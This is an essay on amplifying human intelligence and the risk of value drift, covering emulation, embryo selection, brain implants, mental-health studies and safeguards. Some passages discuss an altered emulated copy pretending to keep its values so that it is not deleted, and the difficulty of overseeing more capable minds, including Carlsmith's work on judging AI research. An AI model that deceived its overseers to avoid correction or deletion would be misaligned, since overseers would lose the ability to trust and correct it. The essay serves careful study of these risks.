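*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* states a related principle called Algernon's law, after a story in which an operation temporarily makes a man a genius. If evolution could have made some change to the brain and did not, the change probably doesn't help people leave descendants, and it may hurt. So if intelligence is an advantage in itself, any easy way of increasing it must have an offsetting drawback.

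Benson-Tilsen lists several replies to this argument. A brain that uses more energy was a burden when food was scarce, but is hardly one now. Engineers can select for intelligence more strongly than evolution did. People may also want to accept lower fertility in exchange for insight, which evolution would never favour. These replies work well if the hidden drawback was energy use or lower fertility, but they don't help if it was reduced stability. For example, a gene variant that made people more original but slightly more prone to delusions might have stayed rare for a reason that still holds.

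Emulation worries him most, partly because the structures beneath the brain's outer layer strongly influence what people want. Their physiology is also more varied than the outer layer's, so modeling them accurately would take much more work. A team in a hurry might therefore produce an emulation with excellent reasoning and crude motives.

Another reason is that engineers would complete an emulation by copying what they could and filling in the remaining details by trial and error. In an ordinary childhood, parents, friends and play supply many of those details. Engineers would presumably judge an emulation by how well it solved problems, since problem-solving is easy to score. An emulation that proved theorems but no longer minded other people's pain could pass such a test. Benson-Tilsen's other methods all start with a normal working brain and alter it, which leaves much less to fill in.

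The forum post *Value drift threat models* suggests why carelessness would do so much harm. Its author expects that anyone who turned them into a superintelligence without caring about their values would probably destroy more of those values than if the author were an agent with an explicitly defined goal. A human's values are spread over feelings, habits and half-formed opinions, so an engineer has no list to copy and check.

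Values can drift even if nobody alters the brain. According to a comment under *Value drift threat models*, a rapid and permanent change of surroundings is enough. People then have to extend their values to strange situations, and they can no longer return to familiar ones to judge whether they approve of the result. An amplified researcher with a healthy brain could drift in this way if she became famous, rich and constantly in demand within a year.

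Benson-Tilsen suspects in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that their surroundings already harm some very clever children in this way. A child who works out what the rules imply, and then sees adults only pretending to follow them, may lose faith in society and look for ways to overturn it alone. Having too few peers can have a milder effect, drawing children towards ambitious projects that need nobody else's cooperation or permission. He says this is speculation and that, for all he knows, the harm could be ten times as common as his lowest guess. If he is right, a child with an edited genome would be at greater risk as the only one in an ordinary school than growing up among a thousand others.

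### Whether drift has already limited human intelligence

The pseudonymous blogger bhauth proposes in *human intelligence may be alignment-limited* that value drift explains why evolution did not make people more intelligent, even though intelligence is so useful. In this account, people become intelligent by improving their own minds during a long childhood. The longer they do this, the further they depart from the goals that evolution gave them, such as having children. At some point the extra ability no longer makes up for the lost interest in using it to reproduce.

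The blogger rejects one rival explanation, that high intelligence needs an unusually precise genome and random mutations keep spoiling it. If that were true, one might expect very intelligent people to resemble each other, since they would all be close to the same ideal. But they differ a great deal, as other people do, including in whether they can picture objects in three dimensions or remember faces. That leaves the blogger with drift as the explanation.

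This is not a strong argument. A genome could be free of harmful mutations and still contain many harmless differences that lead to different styles of thinking. Many things besides mutations and drift could also have limited intelligence, such as the size of the birth canal and the energy a large brain needs.

The post also speculates that the body may lengthen childhood when the environment is safe and food is plentiful, an idea that might eventually be testable. A country that grew rich would then see a one-time rise in intelligence, along with falling birth rates and more people obsessed with their hobbies. The blogger notes that something similar has happened in several countries, but doesn't claim that longer childhoods explain it. Contraception, education and the cost of housing could produce the same birth rates without any change in how long minds take to mature.

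Even if bhauth is right, people can depart from what evolution favoured without departing from their own goals. A woman who has no children because she loves mathematics has drifted in evolutionary terms, but she may be doing exactly what she would want after thinking it through. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger has drifted in the same sense. So the hypothesis implies that more intelligent people's goals are less tied to what evolution favoured, but not that those goals are better or worse.

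Which of the two hypotheses is true would matter to anyone who edits embryos. If mutations are what limits intelligence, removing them might make a child more intelligent with little effect on her motives. If drift is what limits it, greater intelligence would come with less fixed motives, and her kindness would depend more on her upbringing.

### Whether introspection keeps values steady

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* takes a more hopeful view, that people's values become more stable as they get better at introspection. The argument runs roughly like this:

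1. People can observe their own thoughts and motives far better than engineers can observe an AI's.
2. Someone who notices her motives changing can do something about it.
3. Greater general ability brings a finer sense of one's own feelings and better theories about where they come from.
4. So if amplification improves introspection along with intelligence, values will become more stable.

In the drift model, this means that the correction gets stronger. According to the post, most people's values are currently unstable, particularly when they gain power, and few people even try to remain consistent over time.

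Some of the post's examples suggest that noticing a change may not be enough. Someone with depression may know that she wants to enjoy the things she used to enjoy and still be unable to. A man with insomnia knows that he wants to sleep, but his neurons keep him awake. The author expects people who can adjust their own brains to solve some such problems. But a person who can reset her feelings can also reset them badly, and while depressed she may not be the best judge of how to set them.

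Introspection is also less accurate than people think. In a 2012 experiment, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people how far they agreed with various moral statements. They then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements on each form and asked people to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. People who miss a complete reversal within minutes are unlikely to notice a shift of one hundredth in a year. We can't assume that more intelligent people would do better, because they show as much myside bias as everyone else.

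Even perfect introspection would not have kept the judge from becoming cruel. She could have noticed her pity fading year by year and concluded that she was finally seeing defendants as they are. A person can learn what she wants now by introspection, but she needs another source, such as an old diary or a blunt friend, to learn that she used to want something different.

The post uses "value stability" in an unusual sense. Someone has it if she is likely to carry out one decisive act that gives humanity a safe period to think over what it wants, while changing human culture as little as possible. This makes the post's claim easier to defend, because someone who did that within ten years would count as stable even if her values drifted badly afterwards. The definition allows some cultural change because avoiding it altogether seems unachievable. Even protecting people from war alters their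 values, since a generation that grows up without war will value many things differently from its parents.

A commenter under the post would look above all for people who have kept promises when doing so was to their disadvantage and they expected no reward. The author agreed, but admitted they had no principled way to select for such commitment. Yudkowsky was the only person the author could name as a good starting point.

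The same commenter doubts that anyone will find a formula for growing more capable while keeping one's character. People would have to keep working out how to do it as they went, and they could learn from cases of people staying committed through great change. A long marriage is one, but a couple grow together, whereas an amplified person would have to keep caring about people who could no longer follow her work. Religious faith is another, though the commenter thinks religion is basically false and wonders how anyone could keep believing it through a vast increase in ability.

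The post's author replied that this example confuses beliefs with values, because evidence can overturn a belief in God but can't show that compassion is false. The author also expects values to become more stable as intelligence rises. The distinction is sound for someone who simply cares about others, but less so for someone who is charitable because they believe in God.

The author is about 95 percent confident that some sound mathematics exists for how a mind can trust a more intelligent version of itself, but sees only about a 10 percent chance that anyone will work it out before a superintelligence exists, human or artificial.

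### Disabling and non-disabling failures

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* also predicts that most of the bad states a self-modifying mind could fall into would be disabling, like the state of the patient who kept stimulating her own brain. A person who cannot revise her beliefs, or who keeps working on a failed project because she has already put so much into it, gets worse at many things at once. The post's example of a failure that leaves a person's abilities intact is losing empathy for outsiders, which most people have some inherited tendency to do.

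The post seems too optimistic in counting narcissism and confirmation bias among the disabling failures. Vain people often run large organisations successfully. Someone who has confirmation bias only about her moral opinions can still be an excellent chemist, because laboratory work doesn't require her to examine them.

This division matches the four kinds of stability fairly well. A person who loses touch with reality or becomes emotionally unstable usually works less well, and the people around her become alarmed. A change in her character or goals may not affect her work, or may even improve it, for example if she now works during the evenings she used to spend helping friends.

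Suppose, for illustration, that of 100 amplified researchers, 18 break down and can no longer work, while two develop dangerous values but keep working. Colleagues notice the 18 and get them treatment. The other two produce results that look no different from those of the remaining 80. A programme that judged its safety by the number of breakdowns would concentrate on the 18 and might never look for the two.

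Disabling failures can also be dangerous if they are partial or develop slowly. A biologist whose one fixed delusion is that a foreign government is about to release a plague could keep all her technical skill for months. In that time she might build a weapon to deter the attack, and her colleagues might notice only that she was working unusually hard.

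## Evidence on intelligence, mental health and lasting change of character

Mental breakdowns are easier to count than changes of character. Several research teams have counted them among very intelligent people, and their results seem to conflict badly.

### Mensa members

In *High intelligence*, Karpinski, Kinase Kolb and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,715 members of American Mensa, a society for people who have scored in the top 2 percent on an intelligence test. They asked members which conditions a professional had diagnosed them with and compared the answers with national averages.

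| Diagnosed condition | Mensa members | National average |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, other than bipolar disorder | 25.8% | 6.7% |
| Generalised anxiety | 17.8% | 3.1% |
| ADHD | 7.4% | 4.1% |
| Social anxiety | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Bipolar disorder | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Autism | 1.2% | 1.0% |

Members also reported more allergies and asthma. Karpinski and colleagues proposed that clever people react more strongly to their surroundings, which makes them worry and brood, and that the resulting stress disturbs their immune systems.

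In *"Hyper Brains"?*, the blogger Neuroskeptic pointed out two serious faults in the comparison. The national figures for mood disorders came from trained interviewers who applied strict criteria, whereas Mensa members reported what their doctors had told them. And only 55,000 of the 6.5 million Americans in the top 2 percent by IQ belong to Mensa.

The time period may also matter, because the national figure for depression counts people who were depressed within a single year. The Mensa survey asked about current conditions, but members whose depression had ended years before might still have ticked the box. In *Mental health in UK Biobank*, 24 percent of British volunteers met the criteria for depression at some point in their lives, which is close to the Mensa figure.

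Self-selection could produce most of the remaining difference. If highly intelligent Americans had mood disorders, including bipolar disorder, at the national rate of 9.5 percent, about 620,000 of them would have one and 5.9 million would not. The survey reached 995 people with a diagnosis and 2,720 without, or roughly 1 in 620 and 1 in 2,160 of those groups. People with mood disorders would therefore have to be 3.5 times as likely to end up in the survey. Everyone in it had taken an intelligence test, joined the society and answered an email. If people with mood disorders were 1.5 times as likely to take each step, they would be 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 times as likely to take all three.

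There is some evidence that people with problems do select themselves in this way. *Emotional Intelligence and Emotional Hypersensitivity in Gifted Individuals* suggests that some people join Mensa because they have social difficulties and want to belong somewhere. In *Self-selection biases in psychological studies*, Kaźmierczak, Zajenkowska and colleagues (2023) found that people who had applied to take part in paid psychological studies had more symptoms of personality disorder than people who had never applied.

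The most direct evidence on intelligence and mental health comes from Flemish schools. Lavrijsen and Verschueren (2023), in *High Cognitive Ability and Mental Health*, recruited all the seventh-graders in 27 schools, about 3,400 children, and tested their intelligence. Those with an IQ of 120 or more were no worse adjusted than average pupils. But the 82 children who had already been formally identified as gifted reported more problems on several measures. Flanders has no general testing programme, and parents often have a child tested because something is wrong. Being called gifted may also have harmed some of these children.

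*Bright, but allergic and neurotic?* (2022) repeated the Mensa survey with 615 members in five European countries. Depression was again far more common than in the general population, at 4.4 times the usual rate, but allergies and asthma were not. Surveying Mensa again doesn't remove the self-selection. Members in the top 1 percent reported no more conditions than those in the top 2 percent, but this is only mild evidence against intelligence as the cause, because the two cut-offs are about 5 IQ points apart.

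### Volunteers and conscripts

*High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* (Williams, Peyre and colleagues, 2022) used data from UK Biobank, a health study of half a million British volunteers who were not selected for intelligence. It compared 16,137 people whose intelligence scores were at least two standard deviations above the national mean with 236,273 people closer to the mean. No mental disorder was significantly more common among the high scorers, who had 31 percent lower odds of general anxiety and 33 percent lower odds of post-traumatic stress disorder. They had also suffered less abuse and fewer other traumas, which may explain their lower odds of post-traumatic stress disorder.

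Biobank volunteers are healthier than the general population. If illness kept highly intelligent people from volunteering more than it kept others, the study would overstate how healthy intelligent people are compared with others. The study also included too few people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder for a reliable comparison.

Norwegian military records largely avoid the first problem, because the army tested almost every young man. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* (Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) followed 272,351 conscripts through their medical records. In the lowest of nine ability groups, 30 percent of the men were diagnosed with a mental disorder between the ages of 36 and 40, compared with 10 percent in the highest group, which starts at an IQ of about 126. The rate fell across the whole range of ability. Each additional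 7.5 IQ points was associated with 16 percent lower odds of a diagnosis, or 10 percent lower in comparisons between brothers, so family background explains only part of the link. Cleverer men may also be less inclined to see a doctor, which would lower their rate of diagnosis.

Bipolar disorder is the exception. In Norway it had little relation to ability, and *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* describes studies from New Zealand and Sweden in which able people had a higher risk of it. The Swedish study measured school grades, which reflect effort as well as intelligence. This matters because someone in the early stages of mania can be energetic, confident and persuasive, and her colleagues may admire her for weeks before they realise that she is ill.

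Overall, intelligent people seem to have somewhat better mental health than others, at least up to an IQ of about 130. That is reassuring about their contact with reality and emotional balance, but we can infer little from it about their goals.

### What selection might bring with it

Someone who chooses embryos for intelligence also chooses whatever else the same genes affect. A genetic correlation measures this overlap. It is 1 if the genetic influences on two traits match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. In 2018, Jeanne Savage and colleagues estimated such correlations from a genetic study of intelligence in about 270,000 people, and found a positive correlation between intelligence and autism. Jakob Grove and colleagues found a similar correlation in 2019, in a study with more than 18,000 autistic people.

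To see what these correlations could mean, suppose that susceptibility to each condition follows a bell curve and that people past some threshold have the condition. If *r* is the genetic correlation and *h*² is the share of variation that comes from genes, then selection shifts susceptibility by

*r* × *h* (condition) × gain in IQ ÷ *h* (IQ),

with everything in standard deviations. For autism, a gain of 7 IQ points gives 0.2 × 0.89 × 0.47 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 0.12. The table assumes that *h*² is 50 percent for IQ, 80 percent for autism and schizophrenia, 75 percent for ADHD and 40 percent for depression. The starting rates are round numbers.

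| Condition | Genetic correlation with intelligence | Rate now | After a gain of 7 points | After a gain of 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | about 0.2 | 1% | 1.4% | 7% |
| Schizophrenia | about −0.2 | 1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Depression | about −0.3 | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| ADHD | about −0.4 | 5% | 3% | under 0.1% |

The last column is only an extrapolation from the formula, because nobody has observed people so far outside the usual range. Even the smaller changes may be overestimates, because genetic correlations between unrelated people partly reflect upbringing and the tendency of similar people to marry each other, neither of which differs between embryos of the same parents.

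The result for autism is also less settled than the others. *Bright, but allergic and neurotic?* cites evidence for both a positive and a negative genetic link with ability, perhaps partly because autism has several genetic causes. The common variants that make autism more likely tend to go with higher test scores, even in people who are not autistic, as Karpinski and colleagues note from a study of almost 10,000 people, but some rare mutations that cause autism lower intelligence. Selection for IQ would favour the common variants and avoid the rare mutations. Autism is not a kind of instability, and autistic people are not indifferent to others. If more children were autistic, more families and schools would have to adapt.

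An average correlation can hide genetic effects that run in opposite directions. In 2019, Olav Smeland and colleagues found 75 regions of the genome that influence both schizophrenia and intelligence. In 61 of them, the variant that raised the risk of schizophrenia was associated with lower intelligence scores, but in the other 14 it was associated with higher ones. For bipolar disorder they found 12 shared regions, and in 9 of these the riskier variant was associated with higher scores. Someone who selected for intelligence alone would therefore also select some variants that raise the risk of these disorders. Parents could avoid this by scoring embryos for the disorders as well and accepting a smaller gain in IQ. They couldn't usefully score embryos for kindness, because existing genetic scores predict very little about how kind a person will be.

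### Why evolution has not done it already

According to Algernon's law, an easy improvement to the brain probably has a hidden drawback. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) turns a similar idea into a practical test, which Bostrom and Sandberg first published in 2009. The test is to ask why, if a change would be so good for people, they have not already evolved it. A good answer makes the change less suspicious, and Bostrom and colleagues accept three kinds.

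Conditions have changed since scarce food and the birth canal set limits on brain size. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and about 60 percent in newborns. With plenty of food and caesareans, a little more brain growth might now do more good than harm. The case for a drug that lets people sleep less is weaker, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands what else it does.

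Another possible answer is that evolution could not produce the change, or has not had time to. It cannot make silicon chips, and it cannot produce a change that requires several steps if the first step is harmful. It is also slow. A mutation that gives its carriers an advantage of 0.1 percent needs 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from 1 in 10,000 people to half the population. Since most variants that affect intelligence have tiny effects, many useful ones may still be spreading.

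The remaining answer is that people want some things that natural selection does not favor, such as contraception, or greater insight in exchange for lower fertility.

These answers support choosing among existing gene variants fairly well, but they support brain implants less well than they seem to. Evolution could never have built a chip, but Bostrom and colleagues insist that the answer must also explain why evolution didn't produce the chip's effect in some other way. For example, an implant might stop its user from doubting her decisions. Ordinary genes could have made people more confident, so if most people still have doubts, that suggests doubt is useful.

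The test also applies to character. Bostrom and colleagues mention a theory that sociopathy survives because exploiting others benefits the exploiter as long as few people do it. If that is right, making most people more trusting would make exploitation more rewarding for the rest. Evolution's failure to make everyone kinder would then be evidence that kind people are exploited when they live among less kind people.

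Passing the test removes one reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that a change is safe. Evolutionary explanations are easy to invent and hard to check, and a trait may have stayed rare for several reasons.

### How much adults change

Most evidence on whether character lasts comes from questionnaires that people fill in more than once, years apart. Researchers usually report how well people keep their rank relative to others on a trait such as agreeableness. In 2000, Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 studies and found that the correlation between scores about seven years apart rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.64 at thirty and 0.74 after fifty. In a larger analysis in 2022, Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues found that stability stops rising earlier, in young adulthood.

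Over longer periods people change much more. Rodica Damian and colleagues compared the personalities of 1,795 Americans at 16 and 66 and found correlations of around 0.3 between the two ages. Mathew Harris and colleagues compared 174 Scots at 14 and 77 and found no significant stability. But teachers had rated the Scots at 14 and they rated themselves at 77, and a change of rater makes people look less consistent than they are.

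These correlations also don't measure changes that everyone shares. If everyone lost half their compassion, their ranking would stay the same and the correlation would still be 1. The shared changes researchers have found are mostly good, since people tend to become more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable between youth and middle age.

There is less research on values, but some evidence comes from a study that the psychologist Lewis Terman began in the 1920s. It followed about 1,500 Californian children, most of whom had IQs of at least 135. David Sears and Carolyn Funk used records of the participants' political views from 1940 to 1977 and found that most kept their party loyalties and general outlook throughout. Political loyalty is only a small part of a person's values, but this suggests that very intelligent people don't keep reasoning their way into new values.

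Values may last partly because people keep company with others who share them. Theodore Newcomb studied women at Bennington College in the 1930s, many of whom arrived conservative and became liberal among liberal teachers and friends. Most were still liberal in the 1960s, especially those surrounded by people who shared their views, and those who had become conservative again had often married conservative men.

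This evidence is a reasonable guide to an adult who becomes moderately more intelligent and keeps living with her family, but a poor guide to an emulation. The people in these studies grew old alongside friends who aged at the same rate, and the longest study covers about sixty years, which a fast emulation could live through in weeks.

### Electrodes in the brain

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* mentions a woman who stimulated her own thalamus so much that she neglected her obligations. Russell Portenoy and colleagues described her case in 1986. She was 48 and had the electrode to treat chronic pain, not epilepsy as the paper states. She used it all day, stopped washing and looking after her family, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the device from her, but soon demanded it back.

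Her begging suggests that her reflective goals had survived. She craved the stimulation but at least sometimes wished to be free of it, like Lewis's smoker. She could no longer act on that wish herself and needed other people to do it for her. They could take the device away because she was no more powerful than they were. An amplified person who controlled her own implant might have nobody able to do that. The comparison is otherwise weak, because the electrode gave her pleasure but no new abilities, and she is only one patient.

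Surgeons have since given many thousands of people with Parkinson's disease electrodes that send regular pulses into deep parts of the brain. This can greatly reduce tremor and stiffness, but it also changes some patients' mood or behaviour. Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported in 2004 on a 62-year-old Dutch man whom stimulation made manic. With the device off, he was lucid but so disabled that he would have needed a nursing home. In that lucid state, he chose to have it switched back on and live in a psychiatric hospital. Someone whose amplification could not be switched off would be unable to judge their altered self from their original state, as he did.

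It is hard to tell how common such changes are. In 2006, Michael Schüpbach and colleagues reported that 19 of 29 patients felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after the operation. Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2018 that ethicists had inflated the danger by repeatedly citing a few striking cases, when few studies had measured personality directly. Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it also change people, and doctors usually reduce the drugs after surgery. Suddenly being able to walk and travel again may also strain a man's marriage without any change in his character.

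The answer also depends on whom researchers ask. Catharine Lewis and colleagues asked 27 patients and 23 of their caregivers, a year after surgery, whether the patient's personality had changed. About a fifth of the patients and two fifths of the caregivers said it had. The caregivers may have noticed something the patients missed, or they may have been struggling with their own new role. If patients overlook changes in themselves, we can't rely only on an amplified person's word that she feels the same as ever.

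This is the closest available comparison for an adult with a brain implant. It probably overstates the danger in one way, because these electrodes are placed in circuits involved in motivation, in brains that are already ill. It may also understate the danger, because doctors can turn stimulation down within minutes, but if someone had spent ten years learning to think differently with an implant, switching it off would not remove what she had learned.

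### Isolation

Very fast or very capable minds might be lonely, and the crews of Antarctic stations show what long isolation can do. They spend the winter with the same few colleagues and cannot leave. According to a 2008 review by Lawrence Palinkas and Peter Suedfeld, many sleep badly and become irritable or low, and about 5 percent develop a disorder that meets psychiatric criteria. Most recover, and some say the winter did them good. Palinkas found that American sailors who had wintered there had fewer hospital admissions in later years than sailors who had qualified but gone elsewhere. The isolation may still harm the brain. Alexander Stahn and colleagues scanned nine people before and after 14 months at a German station and found that part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, had shrunk by about 7 percent.

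Polar crews resemble a small team of amplified researchers who have only one another for company. But stations screen their crews, and everyone knows when the relief ship or plane will come. The stay is also short by an emulation's standards, since an emulation running at a thousand times normal speed would live through nine months in under seven hours of ordinary time.

Solitary confinement is much harsher, and many prisoners in it report anxiety, rage, confusion and sometimes hallucinations. Researchers disagree about how much of this the isolation causes. Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues followed about 250 Colorado prisoners for a year and found, to their own surprise, that most of those in isolation did not get worse. Critics replied that many prisoners in the comparison groups had also spent time in isolation. Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein and colleagues studied more than 200,000 people released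 from prisons in North Carolina and found that those who had been in solitary were 24 percent more likely to die within a year and 78 percent more likely to die by suicide. Prisons tend to isolate people who were already troubled, which may explain some of the difference.

The psychologist Craig Haney describes how some prisoners adapt to isolation so well that company becomes unbearable, and they withdraw even when they are free to meet people. The same could happen to an emulation, even if, unlike a prisoner, she had absorbing work, had chosen to be alone and could slow down whenever she wanted to talk. If it did, she would not feel lonely or seem ill, but she would stop slowing down to hear what her friends thought of her ideas.

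## Ways to keep values steady while intelligence rises

Amplified people may not notice their values changing, so they would need safeguards that don't depend on their own reports. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement proposes three: visibly altruistic people, slow enhancement and a well-designed institution with good incentives.

### Good people, slow gains and sound institutions

Starting with altruistic people deals with bad initial motives, but it doesn't stop good motives from changing later. Raising their intelligence slowly helps with that, because friends and colleagues have time to notice a change and object while they can still understand the amplified person's work.

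Gene editing would be slow if people waited for edited children to grow up before making larger changes, but they might not wait. A commenter under *HIA and X-risk part 2* expects that a lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood in good health before a second generation gained even 20 or 30 IQ points, and guesses that this would take about fifty years. A reply suggests that $200 million to $1 billion might make much larger gains technically possible within five or ten years. If parents used the method immediately, children with large gains would be born before there were any adults with small ones.

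Rivalry is the main threat to a slow programme. A country that plans to wait fifty years will be tempted to hurry if its neighbour doesn't wait. The halt to AI development that Yudkowsky and Soares want would end the race to build AI, but countries could still race to amplify people.

Good institutions address a different problem, which is that decent people may behave badly when they have something to gain. A researcher who will become famous if she finishes first may play down a flaw in her design. Her employer could pay as much for finding a flaw as for producing a design, and could let people with nothing to gain decide whether to build the design.

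Carlsmith thinks people are comfortable with human motives largely because society limits what any individual can do, which is a reason to take institutions seriously. History doesn't show that people routinely refuse a good chance to take over, so he wouldn't assume that amplified people with such a chance are safe. He adds that humans may be fairly nice but are not especially corrigible (willing to let others correct them or shut them down).

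An institution fails if its overseers can't understand what they are approving. A board of ordinary people could ask one team of amplified researchers to review another team's design, but this works only if the two teams don't share mistakes or interests.

### Choosing people by their record

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* proposes selecting people with long careers of helping others, skill at introspection, good reports from close friends and relatives, and involuntary signs of empathy in their faces and movements. One commenter would look for people who have kept costly promises without hope of reward, and guesses that most successful amplifications, if there are any, would involve a mind keeping a commitment as it grew. Unlike general kindness, a promise to the people alive now specifies whom it protects.

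A record of kept promises could help identify steadfast candidates. Suppose that 10 percent of candidates are steadfast and keep 95 percent of their promises that require sacrifice, while the others keep 60 percent. Each kept promise multiplies the odds that a candidate is steadfast by 0.95 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.6. Someone who keeps five in a row has a 53 percent chance of being steadfast, and someone who keeps ten has a 92 percent chance.

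Kept promises are good evidence of honesty only if the person expected no reward for keeping them, because schemers also keep promises when doing so benefits them. Once candidates know that selectors are looking for kept promises, keeping any promise might be rewarded, so only promises kept before then are good evidence. Even an honest record shows only how someone behaved with ordinary power. In Bendahan's experiment, leaders who scored high on honesty behaved well at first, but power eventually corrupted them too.

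Choosing people by their track record works only for adults and emulations of adults. An embryo has no track record, and embryo editing is one of the more plausible routes to a large gain in intelligence. But if many children grew up with edited genes, an institution could later choose the most trustworthy adults among them for dangerous work.

### Groups and shared errors

Even if each person has a 92 percent chance of being steadfast, the chance that all ten selected people are steadfast is only about 42 percent. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* therefore suggests amplifying a group, which would make it less likely that one person's oddities or loneliness led her in a strange direction.

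How much a group helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose nine people vote on a dangerous idea and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly supporting it.

| How their errors are related | Chance that a majority supports the idea |
|---|---|
| All errors are independent | 0.09% |
| 5% of the time, a shared influence misleads everyone; other errors are independent | 5% |
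| They are identical copies and always agree | 10% |

In the middle case, each member is still wrong only 10 percent of the time, but the group is wrong more than fifty times as often as it would be if their errors were independent. The shared influence could be a teacher they all admire or a fault in an implant they all use. Adding members would hardly help, because the same influence would mislead the new ones too.

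Benson-Tilsen similarly fears, in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, that a large early cohort of amplified people might become a close community whose members think alike and check one another less. They might trust themselves too much, and everyone else might trust them too much. Choosing people from different countries and professions, and amplifying them by different methods, would make shared errors less likely. It would also make disagreement about values more likely, though people with different values can sometimes trade.

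An emulation could form a group by copying itself, but the copies would share its blind spots and create political problems. The commenter who recommends promise-keepers advises anyone planning to share power with copies of herself to first study what goes wrong in democracies. For example, if every copy has a vote, whoever makes the most copies of herself wins the election.

### One change at a time

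The same commenter proposes that a mind improving itself should replace or add small parts one at a time, and leave an earlier version behind to examine the result and undo the change if necessary. This could catch failures that nobody predicted.

Suppose Mara is an emulated mathematician who can hold five ideas in mind and wants to hold six. She might proceed as follows:

1. She writes down her answers to a hundred moral questions and lists the changes in herself that she would refuse to accept.
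2. She makes two copies of herself, enlarges the working memory of one and leaves the other unaltered. Then she pauses.
3. Both copies live and work for a subjective month.
4. Mara resumes and compares them. The unaltered copy shows her how much a month would have changed her anyway.
5. If she approves of the differences, the altered copy continues. Otherwise the unaltered copy does.

The altered copy proves theorems faster, but she no longer believes that charities should always help the nearest people first, because she noticed that this conflicts with three of her other beliefs. She also now rarely calls her sister, whose conversation has come to bore her.

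Mara writes the four beliefs down, sees the conflict and agrees that her altered copy has learned something. The change would have passed a test of problem-solving alone, but she finds no argument behind the boredom, and she doesn't want to lose interest in her sister. So she rejects the change but keeps the insight about charity, which she can now understand without a larger memory.

The method depends on the altered copy being honest, as the commenter notes. If she likes her new self and expects Mara to delete her, she has a strong reason to pretend that she still enjoys talking to her sister. Deleting her might also be wrong. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, hold that AI development should avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. An emulation of a person has a good claim to such consideration.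 Mara could reduce both problems by storing the altered copy and promising to restart her when it is safe, though the offer might not appeal much to the copy.

People with biological brains can't keep an earlier version of themselves in reserve, and nobody can undo the genes a child grew up with.

### When the earlier version can't follow

After many changes, Mara may no longer understand the version she has to judge. She could let each version judge only the next one, but then a slow drift might go unnoticed. Suppose each change makes her more callous by 0.01, on the earlier scale where 1 is thoroughly callous, and a judge notices only differences of 0.05 or more. Every version would approve the next, and after 100 changes Mara would be thoroughly callous.

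If the original Mara judges every version, she will notice the drift at the fifth change, as long as she can still understand that version. If she can follow only three changes ahead, she will lose track before the drift is noticeable. Halving the size of each change doesn't solve this, because she could then follow six changes but the drift would take ten to become visible. Whether she notices it depends on how much her values shift for each gain in ability. Smaller changes would still help her find out which one caused a problem.

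A stored copy could at least preserve an emulation's original values. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction could keep stored information intact for millions or even billions of years. A stored copy of Mara would therefore be a much better record of her values than her own memory, which changes as she does. But when the copy resumed, she would know nothing of what the later versions had learned, and years of study to catch up would change her too. She would also need a way to make the later versions obey her.

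The commenter's solution is several layers of judges. A very old version gives her opinion to an intermediate one, who understands the newest version better and can still undo changes. This helps if people pass on the old version's concerns faithfully. If each does so 95 percent of the time, a chain of ten succeeds only about 60 percent of the time.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith considers a similar problem, in which people may have to judge research by AIs that understand it better than they do. He distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. He doubts that AI assistance would let typical online gig workers evaluate new research in string theory. But someone who can't judge the work directly can study how its producer behaves on easier tasks, and Carlsmith thinks this can be very informative if the producer isn't trying to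 deceive anyone. Mara could likewise test a later version on moral questions she does understand, and examine how engineers made each change.

Values may be especially hard to judge this way. Carlsmith is more optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or proof than about subjects such as philosophy, where they must rely mostly on thinking and often disagree. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge with systematic errors. Judging one's successor is plausibly one of them. Mara may favour versions that resemble her, and so reject moral progress along with corruption.

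She could undo any change she can't understand. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because people can often follow a proof they could never have found. But it would rule out insights that nobody can explain to her, which may include some of the most valuable.

Somebody must also decide who may change the checking procedure. The commenter thinks some version of the person must be able to, because otherwise the procedure will eventually become a pointless formality. But a version who has become callous could then abolish it. Requiring both an old and a new version to agree would prevent that, but it would also give a veto to the old version, who may not understand the proposal.

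### Stopping at the least gain that works

Amplified people would be easier to judge if they stopped increasing their intelligence at the minimum needed to solve the alignment problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

Nobody knows in advance how much amplification is enough. If an amplified team works on the problem for ten years and fails, its members may need more time or more intelligence. Anyone who would enjoy being cleverer has a reason to favour more intelligence, so it would be safer to leave the choice to people who won't receive the next increase.

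An intelligence gain can also be too small. A partly amplified team might produce more convincing ideas but still be unable to tell which ones are wrong, like the alchemists to whom Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers. Benson-Tilsen has a related worry that people who are always the cleverest in the room will overestimate how well they can handle AI. The smallest sufficient gain may therefore be larger than a cautious person would choose.

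### A chosen few or everyone

A small, carefully chosen team might have better motives than the public, but in *HIA and X-risk part 1* Benson-Tilsen gives an argument for wide access:

1. Moral majorities usually restrain the few people who break important moral rules.
2. If only a minority has a powerful technology, rule-breakers might capture it, or the minority might begin to break the rules itself.
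3. The majority would then find it harder to restrain them.
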